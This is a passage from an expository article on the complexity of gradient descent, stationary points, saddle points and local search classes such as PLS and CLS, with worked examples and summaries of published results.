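The channel from node 1 to column 4 runs into column 3 and merges with it. Steepest descent from node 1 therefore ends at 3, whereas the walk in ITER passes through 4 and 5. The reduction still works because 3 is also a solution, and the reduction has to preserve only solutions, not the routes to them.

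The landscape is a grid of points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to N. At the point (x, y), open ground has the value x + y and a channel has the value x − y − 2N − 20. Channels are always lower than open ground, and their values fall to the left and upwards. Every grid point also has a prescribed direction of steepest descent, with a slope of 1/2.

Between the grid points, the function has to be smooth. In each unit square, Fearnley and colleagues use bicubic interpolation, which fits a polynomial with sixteen terms to the values and slopes at the four corners. Along an edge of the square, this polynomial is an ordinary cubic. Suppose the value falls by 1 from one grid point to the next and the slope is −1/2 at both. With t running from 0 to 1 along the edge, the change in value is

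−t/2 − 3t²/2 + t³

and its slope is −1/2 − 3t(1 − t), which never rises above −1/2. There is no flat point on this edge. At a dead end, by contrast, the slopes at two neighbouring grid points have opposite signs, and a smooth function must have slope zero somewhere between them.

The proof has to rule out flat points inside the squares as well as along their edges. The full construction uses 101 kinds of square, which Fearnley and colleagues first checked with an SMT solver, a program that can decide whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution. They later found a proof by hand that uses symmetry to reduce the 101 kinds to four cases. They conclude that no point outside the squares that encode solutions is a 0.01-KKT point, so the gradient at any such point in the interior of the domain is longer than 0.01.

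The grid is exponentially large, but a short program can compute the function. To evaluate it at a point, the program locates the surrounding square, runs the circuit a few times to find the values and slopes at the corners, and interpolates. The last step of the reduction shrinks the landscape to the unit square. This makes its details exponentially small, and the hardness depends on requiring an exponentially small error.

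### END-OF-LINE and the class PPAD

The labyrinth cannot stand alone in open ground. Each column has a raised wall on its left side, which turns descending paths upwards. If a wall began in open ground, its tip would be a local maximum, where the gradient vanishes as it does at a minimum. Fearnley and colleagues therefore attach the labyrinths to a larger landscape that encodes a different problem, END-OF-LINE.

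An instance of END-OF-LINE is a directed graph with 2ⁿ vertices, each with at most one incoming and one outgoing edge. One circuit computes each vertex's successor and another its predecessor. Vertex 1 has an outgoing edge but no incoming one, and the task is to find any other vertex where a line starts or ends. Suppose there are eight vertices, with one line 1 → 4 → 6 → 2 → 8, another line 7 → 3, and vertex 5 on its own. The solutions are 8, 7 and 3. A solution always exists because the graph is finite and the line from vertex 1 cannot loop, so it must end somewhere. It cannot return to vertex 1, which has no incoming edge, or to any later vertex on the line, which already has its one incoming edge.

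PPAD is the class of TFNP problems that reduce to END-OF-LINE. A score guarantees that the search ends in PLS, but PPAD has no score, and its search ends because lines never merge. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game belongs to PPAD, as do many versions of the problem of finding a Brouwer fixed point. Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself maps some point to itself. Most theorists believe that neither PPAD nor PLS contains the other, and this has been proved in the black-box setting.

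In the landscape, the vertices lie along the diagonal. An edge to a higher-numbered vertex becomes a trench that falls along its length, and an edge to a lower-numbered vertex becomes a ridge that rises along its length. Wherever a trench or ridge starts or stops without meeting another, there is a stationary point, and the vertex there is a solution. (The corner at vertex 1 is specially designed to avoid a stationary point.) At vertex 4 in the example, one trench leads smoothly into the next. But at vertex 6 a trench meets a ridge, and at vertex 2 a ridge meets a trench. Both meetings unavoidably create a stationary point, although neither vertex is a solution.

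Fearnley and colleagues put a labyrinth at each of these meeting points, with its walls attached to the ridge. The unavoidable stationary points then lie only at the dead ends inside, and finding one solves the ITER instance. Any stationary point in the landscape therefore gives a solution to either the END-OF-LINE instance or the ITER instance.

### Gradient descent on a bounded region

The problem of solving either of two such instances is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS. The construction therefore shows that finding a KKT point of a smooth function on the unit square is hard for this class. Fearnley and colleagues show that finding a KKT point is also complete for the class, both on the unit square and on any bounded polytope, and that finding a point where gradient descent stops is complete in the same settings. They use projected gradient descent,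 which moves any step that leaves the region back to the nearest point inside. "Stops" can mean that the next step lowers the function by at most ε or that it moves the point by at most ε. Under either definition, the gradient descent problem and the KKT problem reduce to each other.

The search belongs to PLS for the same reason as the search for ε-stationary points. It also belongs to PPAD, because a projected gradient step maps the region continuously to itself and so has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem.

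In 2011 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou had defined the class CLS through a continuous version of LOCALOPT. Its input is a continuous map g from the cube [0,1]³ to itself and a continuous score p, and the task is to find a point x with

p(g(x)) ≥ p(x) − ε

They conjectured that CLS is strictly smaller than PPAD ∩ PLS, and many theorists agreed, because the only complete problems anyone knew for the intersection were artificial pairs like the one above. But gradient descent is a case of continuous local search, with g as the step and p as the function. If it is already hard for the whole intersection, the two classes must be equal:

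CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS

Completeness for CLS is weaker evidence of hardness than completeness for PLS. Given any PPAD problem and any PLS problem, a fast algorithm for KKT points would solve one of the two, but nobody could choose which. All the PLS-complete problems could remain as hard as before. Still, such an algorithm would be very surprising, and the cryptographic evidence from the previous section also applies to CLS.

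The hard functions can be simpler than this landscape if the number of variables can grow. Later work proved that finding a KKT point is CLS-complete even for quadratic polynomials on a box, as Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026) recount in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization*.

### Why removing the boundary makes the search harder

Weights in a neural network usually have no hard limits, so the unconstrained problem is closer to training. Hollender and Zampetakis proved that finding an ε-stationary point of a smooth, bounded function on the whole plane, or in any higher dimension, is PLS-complete, so removing the constraints does not make the problem easier.

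The construction needs only ITER. It repeats one square tile across the plane, which keeps the function bounded. The values and slopes on opposite edges of the tile match, so the copies fit together smoothly. Each tile must contain a minimum and a maximum, and both are stationary points. One box inside the tile therefore encodes the ITER instance for minima, and another, rotated by 180 degrees, encodes it for maxima. Outside the boxes, the gradient is never zero.

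A boundary makes the search easier because it adds solutions. The falling S-shaped curve 1/(1 + eˣ) has slope −0.0066 at x = 5, so x = 5 is not a 0.001-stationary point. But on the interval from 0 to 5, it is a KKT point, because the boundary blocks further descent. The two-dimensional construction needs END-OF-LINE for the same reason. If one could surround a labyrinth with a boundary without creating new KKT points, every PLS problem would reduce to a CLS problem, and the two classes would be equal.

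The PPAD half of the argument also depends on the boundary, because Brouwer's theorem needs a bounded region. For example, the map that sends x to x + 1 is continuous on the whole line but has no fixed point. Without a boundary, a nearly stationary point is guaranteed to exist only because the function's value cannot fall forever.

Hollender and Zampetakis still have to fit the unbounded plane into a finite PLS problem. Restricting the search to a large square would create false solutions at its edge. They avoid these by calling a point valid only if its value is low enough that a descent from the origin could have reached it without passing a nearly stationary point. Every point on the edge is invalid, and their local search sends invalid points back to the origin, so no point on the edge is a solution. PLS allows these jumps, but CLS does not because it requires continuous maps.

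Finding KKT points therefore reduces to finding stationary points, but in the black-box setting no efficient reduction exists in the other direction. The number of queries also differs. For suitably scaled functions of two variables, finding an ε-stationary point takes about 1/ε queries without a boundary and about 1/√ε on the unit square, up to constant factors. At ε = 10⁻⁶, these bounds are about a million queries without a boundary and a thousand on the unit square.

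The proof that the problem is in PLS requires only that the function cannot fall more than a fixed amount below its starting value. Any loss that is never negative meets this condition.

### Avoiding saddle points

A stationary point may be a saddle point, which is of little use to a trainer who wants a minimum. A second-order stationary point must also satisfy a condition on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian's smallest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction in which the function bends downward most. The usual definition requires

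‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and λₘᵢₙ(∇²f(x)) ≥ −√(ρε)

where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian can change. This excludes most saddle points but not every point that fails to be a minimum. The function −x³ meets the condition at 0, yet it falls to the right.

*The Computational Complexity of Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos et al., 2024) proves that finding a second-order stationary point without constraints is also PLS-complete. The hardness proof uses the same kind of landscape, with smoother interpolation so that the Hessian is continuous too. The landscape has stationary points only near encoded solutions, and every second-order stationary point is also an ordinary one, so it must lie near a solution.

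Membership in PLS is harder to prove, because a local search that looks only at neighbours on a grid can get stuck at a saddle point. The paper gives the example x²y − xy, which has a saddle point at (0, 0). The four nearest grid points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all have the same value as the origin, so the search stops there. Along the diagonal x = y = t, however, the function equals t³ − t², which falls as t moves slightly away from 0. To avoid getting stuck, the local search can also step in the direction of most negative curvature whenever the gradient is small.

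The 2024 paper listed the second-order problem on a bounded region as NP-hard, but its complexity depends on how the definition treats points on the boundary. The more lenient definition tests curvature only along directions that stay on every face the point touches, and this test takes polynomial time. Kontogiannis and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding such a point is PLS-complete, even on the unit square. The stricter definition tests every direction that leads into the region without initially going uphill. Finding a point that meets it is PLS-complete in any fixed dimension of two or more, but if the dimension can grow, even checking a candidate is coNP-hard.

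Requiring solutions to avoid saddle points raises the complexity class from CLS to PLS if the domain has a boundary, but doesn't change it otherwise. The hardness remains even when all approximate KKT points lie well inside the square, with both coordinates between 1/12 and 11/12, so the boundary itself is not the cause. In the 2026 paper's landscape, the regions connecting the edge of the square to the ITER channels contain extra stationary points, but at each of these points the function curves markedly downward in some direction.

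Local Max-Cut shows the effect in a simpler form. Each vertex of the graph gets a coordinate between 0 and 1, and f is minus the weight of the cut, where an edge between i and j contributes its weight times xᵢ + xⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ. An edge then counts fully if its ends have coordinates 0 and 1, and not at all if both have 0 or both have 1. For the triangle with weights 4, 2 and 1, the centre (½, ½, ½) has gradient zero. It is a KKT point that can be found without knowing the weights, and it gives no information about good cuts. But f curves downward there, for example when a's coordinate rises and b's falls by the same amount. In the paper's reduction from Local Max-Cut, which also uses a quadratic function, the second-order points lie only at the corners of the cube, where every vertex is on a definite side of the cut.

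In some deterministic methods, such as gradient descent with a fixed step size, the next point is an efficiently computable, continuous function of the current one. Kontogiannis and colleagues conclude that, unless PLS = CLS, no such method can guarantee that every point where it nearly stops moving is a second-order point.

The double-well function (x² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a maximum at 0, shows the difficulty. A method that goes downhill must move left from points just left of 0 and right from points just right of it. If the movement depends continuously on the position, it must be zero at 0, so the method stays at the maximum if it starts there. The rule x' = (x + 1)/2 is continuous and always converges to 1, but from −1 it first moves uphill to 0. It also requires knowing where a minimum is, which is the problem to be solved for a general function.

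The barrier does not apply to methods that make abrupt choices. For example, SNAP switches between gradient steps and steps along negative curvature, and it finds second-order points under the lenient definition in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. The theorem also does not cover methods that add random noise.

### True local minima

Finding a true local minimum is harder still. *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020) reviews Murty and Kabadi's proof that even checking whether a point is a local minimum is coNP-hard. If a quadratic function xᵀQx is negative anywhere in the region where all coordinates are at least zero, it is also negative at points in the region arbitrarily close to the origin, because halving x divides the value by four. The origin is therefore a local minimum over this region exactly when the function is never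 negative there, and deciding this is coNP-hard.

This does not settle how hard it is to find some local minimum, because another point may be easy to recognise as one. For 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂², the origin is not a local minimum, since the value at (0, 1) is −2. But (1, 0) is a local minimum, because nearby points of the region have x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ > x₂, so the value 2x₂(x₁ − x₂) is not negative. Pardalos and Vavasis listed the complexity of finding a local minimum as an open problem in 1992.

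Ahmadi and Zhang answered it with a reduction from the stable set problem, which asks whether a graph has r vertices with no edges between them. They set k = r − ½ and minimise

k·(Σ xᵢ² + 2 Σ xᵢxⱼ) − (Σ xᵢ)²

where the middle sum runs over the edges of the graph. All coordinates must be at least zero, and their sum must stay below a very large bound. If the graph has no stable set of size r, the origin is the only local minimum. If it has one, every local minimum lies on the distant face where the sum reaches its bound.

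With two vertices and r = 2, k is 1.5. If an edge joins them, the function is ½(x₁ + x₂)², and the only minimum is at the origin. If there is no edge, it is ½x₁² + ½x₂² − 2x₁x₂, which equals −t² when both coordinates are t, so it decreases along that line all the way to the far face. Anyone who can locate a local minimum can therefore answer the question about the graph. A very rough location is enough, because the face can be exponentially far away. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a point within distance cⁿ of a local minimum, for any constant c, where n is the number of variables.

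In both cases the gradient is zero at the origin, so the origin is a KKT point and is easy to find. It also passes the lenient second-order test, because no direction stays on all the faces that meet there. The only hard part is telling a minimum from other stationary points, and the problems in PLS and CLS don't require this because those other points also count as solutions.

| What the search must find | Bounded region | No boundary |
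|---|---|---|
| ε-stationary or ε-KKT point | CLS-complete from dimension two (Fearnley and colleagues) | PLS-complete from dimension two (Hollender and Zampetakis) |
| Second-order stationary point | PLS-complete from dimension two; under the stricter definition, only for fixed dimension (Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) | PLS-complete (Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2024) |
| True local minimum | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, even for quadratics (Ahmadi and Zhang) | NP-hard to decide whether one exists, for polynomials of degree four (Ahmadi and Zhang) |

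### Predicting the path of gradient descent

Predicting what gradient descent will do is a separate problem from finding a stationary point, and it can be very hard even when the optimum is easy to find.

In *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018) study online gradient descent, which takes one step for each training example in turn. Their main case is the support vector machine, a linear classifier that labels an input u by the sign of w·u, where w is the vector of weights. The loss on an example with label y = ±1 is max{0, 1 − y(w·u)}. In the simplest version, with step size 1, the method adds yu to w if y(w·u) is below 1 and otherwise leaves w unchanged.

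This rule is enough to simulate a computer. A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a bit without a value yet. Two examples can erase a bit. The first has input 2 at that weight's position, zeros elsewhere and label +1. It leaves a weight of +1 unchanged and turns −1 into +1. The second has input 1 at the same position, zeros elsewhere and label −1, and it turns the +1 into 0. Other short sequences of examples copy bits and compute logic gates, so one pass through a suitable data set evaluates a whole circuit. The last examples in the pass copy the circuit's output back to its input, and the next pass runs the circuit again on that output.

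Repeated passes can therefore carry out any computation that needs only polynomial memory. Given the data, it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether the first weight ever becomes positive. The same is true of ReLU networks with one hidden layer and the squared loss, though apparently not of ordinary linear regression.

Yet the loss of a support vector machine is convex, so every local minimum is global, and standard methods find the optimum efficiently. With the usual penalty on large weights, online gradient descent ends up close to that optimum, and the computation takes place in small movements around it. Computing the optimum is therefore enough to predict roughly where training will end, and only the fine detail is intractable.

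The result also covers stochastic gradient descent if every pass uses the examples in the same order, but only when an adversary chooses both the data and the order.

The simplex method can also encode PSPACE computations. *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* (Fearnley and Savani, 2014) proves that, when the method chooses the next corner by Dantzig's original rule, finding the solution it computes is PSPACE-complete.

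A method can also be slow but predictable. *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory* (2014) conjectures that almost all known deterministic rules for the simplex method are as hard to predict as Dantzig's, but identifies the shadow vertex rule as an exception. This rule takes exponentially many steps in the worst case, yet one can predict its path in polynomial time.

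## How coarse precision and random perturbation remove the hardness

The landscapes that make stationary points hard to find have exponentially fine detail, and a solver has to resolve all of it. When a moderately small gradient is good enough, gradient descent finds one efficiently, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### A bound on the number of steps

The proof assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate. For some smoothness constant L, the gradients at any two points x and y differ by at most L‖x − y‖. Fearnley and colleagues derive from this a version of Taylor's theorem, which limits how far the function can rise above its tangent:

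f(y) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) + (L/2)‖y − x‖²

Gradient descent with step size 1/L moves from x to y = x − ∇f(x)/L. The middle term is then −‖∇f(x)‖²/L and the last one is ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), so

f(y) ≤ f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L)

A step from a point where the gradient is longer than ε therefore lowers f by at least ε²/(2L). If f can fall by at most B in total, the run contains at most 2LB/ε² such steps.

The one-weight network from the first section has the loss (6 − 2w)², whose slope 8w − 24 changes at a rate of 8, so L = 8. At w = 1 the slope is −16, and the guaranteed drop is 256/16 = 16. A step of size 1/8 moves w from 1 to 3, where the loss is zero, so the actual drop is also 16. Step sizes above 2/L can overshoot. With η = 0.3, w moves from 1 to 5.8 and the loss rises from 16 to about 31.

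With B = 10 and L = 100, the bound is 2 × 10⁵ steps at ε = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁹ at ε = 0.001. At ε = 2⁻⁵⁰ it is about 2.5 × 10³³ steps, which would take about 80 quadrillion years at a billion steps per second.

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. Each step takes more computation in a larger network, but the network needs more steps only if L or B is also larger. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) calls gradient descent the best-known method with such a dimension-free guarantee.

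### Why the hardness theorems need many digits

The bound on gradient descent's steps is compatible with the hardness theorems because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. Written in binary, ε = 2⁻⁵⁰ takes about fifty digits, so the number of steps a polynomial-time algorithm takes can be at most some fixed power of fifty. Each further binary digit of precision quadruples the bound for gradient descent, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of digits.

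In one dimension, bisection meets the stricter standard, using on the order of log(LB/ε) queries. In the example with ε = 2⁻⁵⁰, the base-2 logarithm is about 60. Hollender and Zampetakis conclude from their completeness theorem that no algorithm for two or more dimensions can run in time polynomial in log(LB/ε) unless every PLS problem can be solved in polynomial time.

Fearnley and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem requires either an exponentially small ε or an exponentially large L. They write that "the inverse-exponential parameters are a necessary evil", since gradient descent would otherwise solve the problem in polynomial time, even in high dimension. For the unit cube with n variables, where L also bounds the slope of f, their argument gives at most 16√n·L²/ε² steps. With a million variables, L = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.6 × 10¹⁰ steps. It depends on n only because f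 can fall further across a cube with more dimensions.

Gradient descent can take exponentially many steps on a landscape only if the ratio LB/ε² is exponentially large. The labyrinth meets this condition even with a coarse ε. Before the reduction shrinks it to the unit square, its gradient is longer than 0.01 everywhere except near solutions, but its heights range over roughly 5N, where N is the exponentially large side length of the grid, so B is exponentially large. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio, because replacing f(x) with a·f(bx) multiplies B by a, L by ab² and the gradient by ab.

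Local Max-Cut depends in the same way on the number of digits in the weights. When the weights are whole numbers up to W, each improving flip adds at least 1 to the cut, so local search makes at most W times as many flips as there are edges. For a graph with 1,000 edges, the limit is 1,000 flips if every weight is 1 and about 10¹⁸ if the weights have fifty binary digits.

### Approximate local optima

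A search can also ignore small improvements. Suppose the objective is a sum of weights, and we accept any solution that no neighbour improves on by more than a fraction δ. Orlin, Punnen and Schulz proved in 2004 that one can find such a solution in time polynomial in the length of the instance and in 1/δ, provided that searching a single neighbourhood is efficient.

For Max-Cut, the search accepts a flip only if it raises the value of the cut by more than a factor of 1 + δ. With 1,000 edges and whole-number weights up to 2⁶⁴, the value of a non-empty cut lies between 1 and about 1.8 × 10²². At δ = 0.01, each flip multiplies the value by more than 1.01, so the search can make at most about 5,150 flips.

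The hardness returns if δ has as many digits as the weights. If δ is smaller than 1 divided by the total edge weight, an improvement by less than a fraction δ would be smaller than 1. This is impossible when the weights are whole numbers, so every approximate local optimum is exact. An algorithm whose running time was polynomial in the number of digits of δ would therefore solve Local Max-Cut in polynomial time.

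In Max-Cut, an approximate local optimum is also guaranteed to cut a minimum fraction of the total weight. At an exact local optimum, at least half of the weight at each vertex crosses the cut, so summing over the vertices shows that the cut contains at least half of the total weight. For an approximate optimum with n vertices, the same sum gives a fraction of at least 1/(2 + nδ/2), which is 40 per cent for n = 100 and δ = 0.01. The approximate optimum may still differ from every exact local optimum in many vertices.

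Approximation doesn't always make the problem easier. In a congestion game, an approximate equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could cut their own cost by more than a factor of α by switching alone. Skopalik and Vöcking proved in 2008 that finding one is PLS-complete for every α computable in polynomial time, so the problem remains PLS-complete even when α is 1,000.

The counting argument fails here because it measures improvements relative to the total. If the potential φ is 10¹² and a player reduces their cost from 2 to 0.5, that cost falls by a factor of four, but φ falls by only 1.5. A very long sequence of such moves can therefore occur before φ reaches its minimum.

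### How many queries other methods need

Gradient descent is not necessarily the fastest method at coarse precision. Theorists measure the room for improvement by counting queries in the black-box setting.

In high dimension, no algorithm can improve on gradient descent's worst-case query bound by more than a constant factor. Carmon and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a function with smoothness constant L on which it needs at least a constant times LB/ε² queries. This holds even if the algorithm is randomised and each query returns all the function's derivatives at the queried point.

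The hard functions are built around a chain of directions. The gradient stays large until the search has moved along every direction, and a query gives information about the next direction only after the search has moved along the previous one. Randomly rotating the function prevents an algorithm from guessing the directions in advance.

A chain of this length needs many dimensions. If T is the number of queries, the construction against deterministic algorithms uses 1 + 2T dimensions and the one against randomised algorithms uses about T² log T. At ε = 0.01, with the other constants set to 1, T is about 10,000, so the first construction needs about 20,000 dimensions and the second about a billion.

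In two dimensions, a method can do better by enclosing a solution in a region and shrinking that region. For a nonnegative function f, Hollender and Zampetakis start with a square that extends 2f(x₀)/ε in each direction from the starting point x₀. If the square contained no ε-stationary point, f would fall by at least ε per unit of length along the path of steepest descent from x₀ and would drop below zero before the path reached the edge. This is impossible, so the square must contain a solution. The algorithm then queries points along two lines that cut the region into thirds and uses the values to decide which outer third it can discard while still guaranteeing that the rest contains a solution.

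The method takes on the order of √(LB)/ε queries, which is about 32,000 for B = 10, L = 100 and ε = 0.001, compared with two billion steps for gradient descent. No method can improve on the 1/ε scaling, because a black-box solver for ITER has to look at about 2ⁿ nodes. But in d dimensions the number of queries grows as 1/ε^(d−1), which is no better than gradient descent at d = 3 and much worse for larger d.

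Much of the advantage in low dimension comes from knowing the values of f as well as its gradients. Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026), in *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness*, studied methods that see only gradients. Other researchers had conjectured that randomness would not help such methods in two or more dimensions. Zhou and colleagues refuted this with a randomised method for two dimensions that takes about ε^(−4/3) queries. With L and B fixed and logarithmic factors left out, the numbers of queries are:

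| Dimension | Values and gradients | Gradients only, deterministic | Gradients only, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | log(1/ε) | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| Two | 1/ε | 1/ε² | at most 1/ε^(4/3) |
| Above roughly 1/ε² (deterministic) or 1/ε⁴ (randomised) | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |

Smoother functions allow slightly faster methods in high dimension. If the Hessian also changes at a limited rate, methods that use only values and gradients can succeed with about 1/ε^(7/4) evaluations, and Zhou and colleagues prove that randomness cannot lower this exponent. At ε = 0.001, 1/ε^(7/4) is smaller than 1/ε² by a factor of less than six.

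Parallel computing does not shorten the search in the worst case either. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (2025) shows that in sufficiently high dimension, an algorithm still needs about 1/ε² rounds of queries, even if it sends many queries in each round. The paper also covers stochastic gradient descent, in which each gradient is a noisy estimate with variance σ². The best possible number of queries is then about 1/ε² + σ²/ε⁴. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the noise raises this number from ten thousand to about a hundred million.

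These lower bounds are unconditional and show that finding a stationary point can be slow. But above one dimension they are powers of 1/ε, so the problem remains tractable at any fixed, moderate precision.

### Random noise in the problem

The hard instances of Local Max-Cut depend on the exact digits of their weights, and adding a little random noise scrambles the last digits. Smoothed analysis studies how long an algorithm takes on a worst-case instance after such a perturbation. Spielman and Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice.

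Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, let an adversary choose the graph and a separate probability distribution for each edge weight between −1 and 1. The only restriction is that no distribution has a density above φ. Uniform noise over an interval of width 0.001, for example, corresponds to φ = 1,000. They prove that, with high probability, single-vertex local search stops within

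φ·n^(O(√log n))

flips, where n is the number of vertices. The bound holds for every starting cut and every rule for choosing the next flip. It is quasipolynomial, and it improves on an earlier bound of φ·n^(O(log n)) by Etscheid and Röglin. If the hidden constants were 1, n = 1,000 would give about 8 × 10⁷ flips instead of 5 × 10²⁰, both multiplied by φ.

The proof starts from the fact that a cut weighs at most about n², so nearly all the flips in a very long run must have tiny gains. Each gain is a sum of edge weights with plus and minus signs, so the probability that it lies between 0 and a small number t is at most φt. If k flips were independent, the probability that all their gains fall in that range would be at most (φt)ᵏ, which is small enough to rule out every possible sequence of flips at once.

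Flips are not independent, because the same edges recur. Etscheid and Röglin showed that every run of 5n flips contains a stretch in which at least about a 1/log n share of the flips behave as if they were independent. Chen and colleagues raised this share to about 1/√log n by leaving some flips out of the stretch.

For several kinds of graph the bound is polynomial:

- In complete graphs, noise affects every pair of vertices. Angel, Bubeck and colleagues (2016) proved a bound of order φ⁵n^15.1, and *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (2018) lowered it to φn^7.83.
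- Elsässer and Tscheuschner covered graphs whose vertices have at most about log n edges each. These include the graphs with at most five edges per vertex for which they had proved that Local Max-Cut is PLS-complete.
- Schwartzman, in *Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs*, covered graphs whose edges can be divided among slightly fewer than log n forests. Planar graphs, which need only three, are an example.

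*Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* describes proving a polynomial bound for all graphs as a major open problem. Angel and colleagues also point out that a Hopfield network settles by local search with a randomly chosen improving vertex, so the results apply to those networks too.

A local optimum of a graph with slightly perturbed weights is an approximate local optimum of the original graph. Suppose a vertex has ten edges and the noise shifts each weight by at most 0.0005. The gain from flipping that vertex then changes by at most 0.005. So if a cut is locally optimal in the noisy graph, flipping the vertex can improve the cut in the original graph by at most 0.005.

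A small perturbation does not make every local search fast. In 3-FLIP, each move can take up to three vertices across the cut. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023) constructs graphs on which this search can take 2^Ω(√n) steps even with noisy edge weights. Theorems about noisy edge weights also do not cover the loss of a neural network, where the corresponding perturbation would be in the training data.

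### Random noise in the search

Coarse precision also makes second-order stationary points easy to find. Suppose the gradient is short but the function curves downward by more than √(ρε) in some direction, where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. A move of length 2√(ε/ρ) along that direction, with the sign chosen so that the gradient does not point uphill, lowers f by at least

(2/3)·√(ε³/ρ)

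A search can make at most 1.5·B·√(ρ/ε³) such moves. For B = 10, ρ = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 150,000. The local search by Kontogiannis and colleagues uses moves of this kind, which require information about the Hessian that plain gradient descent does not compute.

Gradient descent can escape a saddle point without this information, unless it starts exactly on the line that leads into it. In the saddle example from the first section, the escape took roughly seventy steps from an offset of 0.001, and it would take about 290 from an offset of 10⁻¹². A single saddle point therefore causes a long delay only if the offset is extremely small.

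A sequence of saddle points can produce such offsets. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) proves that plain gradient descent can take exponential time even from fairly natural random starting points. In the paper's construction, while descent is leaving one saddle point, the function curves upward along the direction that leads away from the next. Descent therefore shrinks the offset in that direction, and each escape takes several times as long as the one before.

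Suppose the first escape from a saddle point takes seventy steps and each later one takes four times as long as the one before. Ten escapes then take about 24 million steps, and twenty take about 26 trillion. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, shows that an exponential delay can occur with only two variables if the search starts in an exponentially thin band around the line into the saddle point.

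Perturbed gradient descent adds a small random displacement when the gradient becomes small. This restores the offset at every saddle point, so in the example escaping one takes about 70 steps and escaping twenty takes about 1,400. Jin and others proved in 2017 that, up to logarithmic factors, the method finds an approximate second-order stationary point in as many steps as plain gradient descent needs to find an ordinary stationary point. Du and colleagues conclude that plain gradient descent is inherently slower than the perturbed version. The delay was therefore a weakness of plain gradient descent, since the perturbed version handles the same functions easily.

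### What a small gradient leaves open

An ε-stationary point may be neither good nor close to a local optimum. If a loss falls with a slope of 0.0005 over a distance of 10,000 before reaching its minimum, then at ε = 0.001 every point on the slope is a valid solution, even the upper end, which is 5 units above the minimum and 10,000 away from it. In reinforcement learning, the gradient can similarly be tiny on a plateau where the reward is poor.

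The Chebyshev-Rosenbrock function is a known example of this gap. It has only one stationary point, but Jarre showed that any algorithm that chooses its step size by line search needs exponentially many steps to get close to the minimum value. Carmon and colleagues, citing Cartis and others, explain that this is consistent with the step bound because such an algorithm can reach a point with a small gradient much earlier, while the value is still well above the minimum.

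Requiring a nearly optimal value also brings back the dependence on dimension. Carmon and colleagues cite a theorem by Nemirovski and Yudin that finding a point within ε of the global minimum can take at least about (1/ε)^(d/p) queries, where d is the dimension and p the number of derivatives that change at a limited rate. With d = 100, p = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹⁰⁰. Some versions of matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table, are exceptions because one can prove that every second-order stationary point is nearly a global minimum.

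The step bound also does not show which of many ε-stationary points gradient descent will reach, and it is useful only if L is moderate. A short program can compute a function with an enormous L. For example, doubling x fifty times and taking the sine gives sin(2⁵⁰x), whose values stay between −1 and 1 but whose smoothness constant is 2¹⁰⁰. How large L becomes in actual training has to be measured.

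Functions with kinks, such as the losses of ReLU networks, may have no finite L. The slope of |w| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so a search may jump back and forth across the minimum without finding a small gradient. Theorists therefore use a weaker target called a Goldstein stationary point, which is a point where some average of the gradients within a distance δ has length at most ε. For |w|, any point within δ of zero qualifies, because the slopes on the two sides cancel. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) proves that the best known methods for this target are optimal up to a constant factor. They need on the order of 1/(δε³) gradients, which is a hundred million for δ = ε = 0.01.

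## Whether machine learning losses contain the hard instances

The hardness theorems for PLS and CLS apply to any function that a short program can compute. LOCALOPT, as Hollender and Zampetakis define it, takes two arbitrary circuits as input, and the smooth landscapes inherit this freedom because a circuit decides where each channel turns. A training loss has a more rigid form:

f(x) = ℓ(N(x, u₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(N(x, uₘ), yₘ)

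where N(x, u) is the output of a fixed network with weights x on the input u, y is the wanted output, and ℓ measures the error. Whoever sets the problem can choose the examples and perhaps the size of the network, but every term has the same shape.

Finding an ε-stationary point of a smooth training loss is still in PLS, because upper bounds for smooth functions also apply to this special case. The lower bounds do not apply to training losses without a further proof that turns each hard instance into a data set.

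Neural networks can compute any circuit, but this does not by itself put a hard instance in the training loss, because they compute the circuit as a function of their input u, whereas training varies the weights. One could freeze almost all the weights at values that encode the hard instance and let training change only two biases in the first layer, which would act as the coordinates. Ordinary training freezes no weights, so the search can change the instance itself as well as its position in it.

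Nobody appears to have published a proof that training a standard deep network on its usual losses is PLS-hard or CLS-hard. The closest known result concerns contrastive learning.

### Triplets and Local Max-Cut

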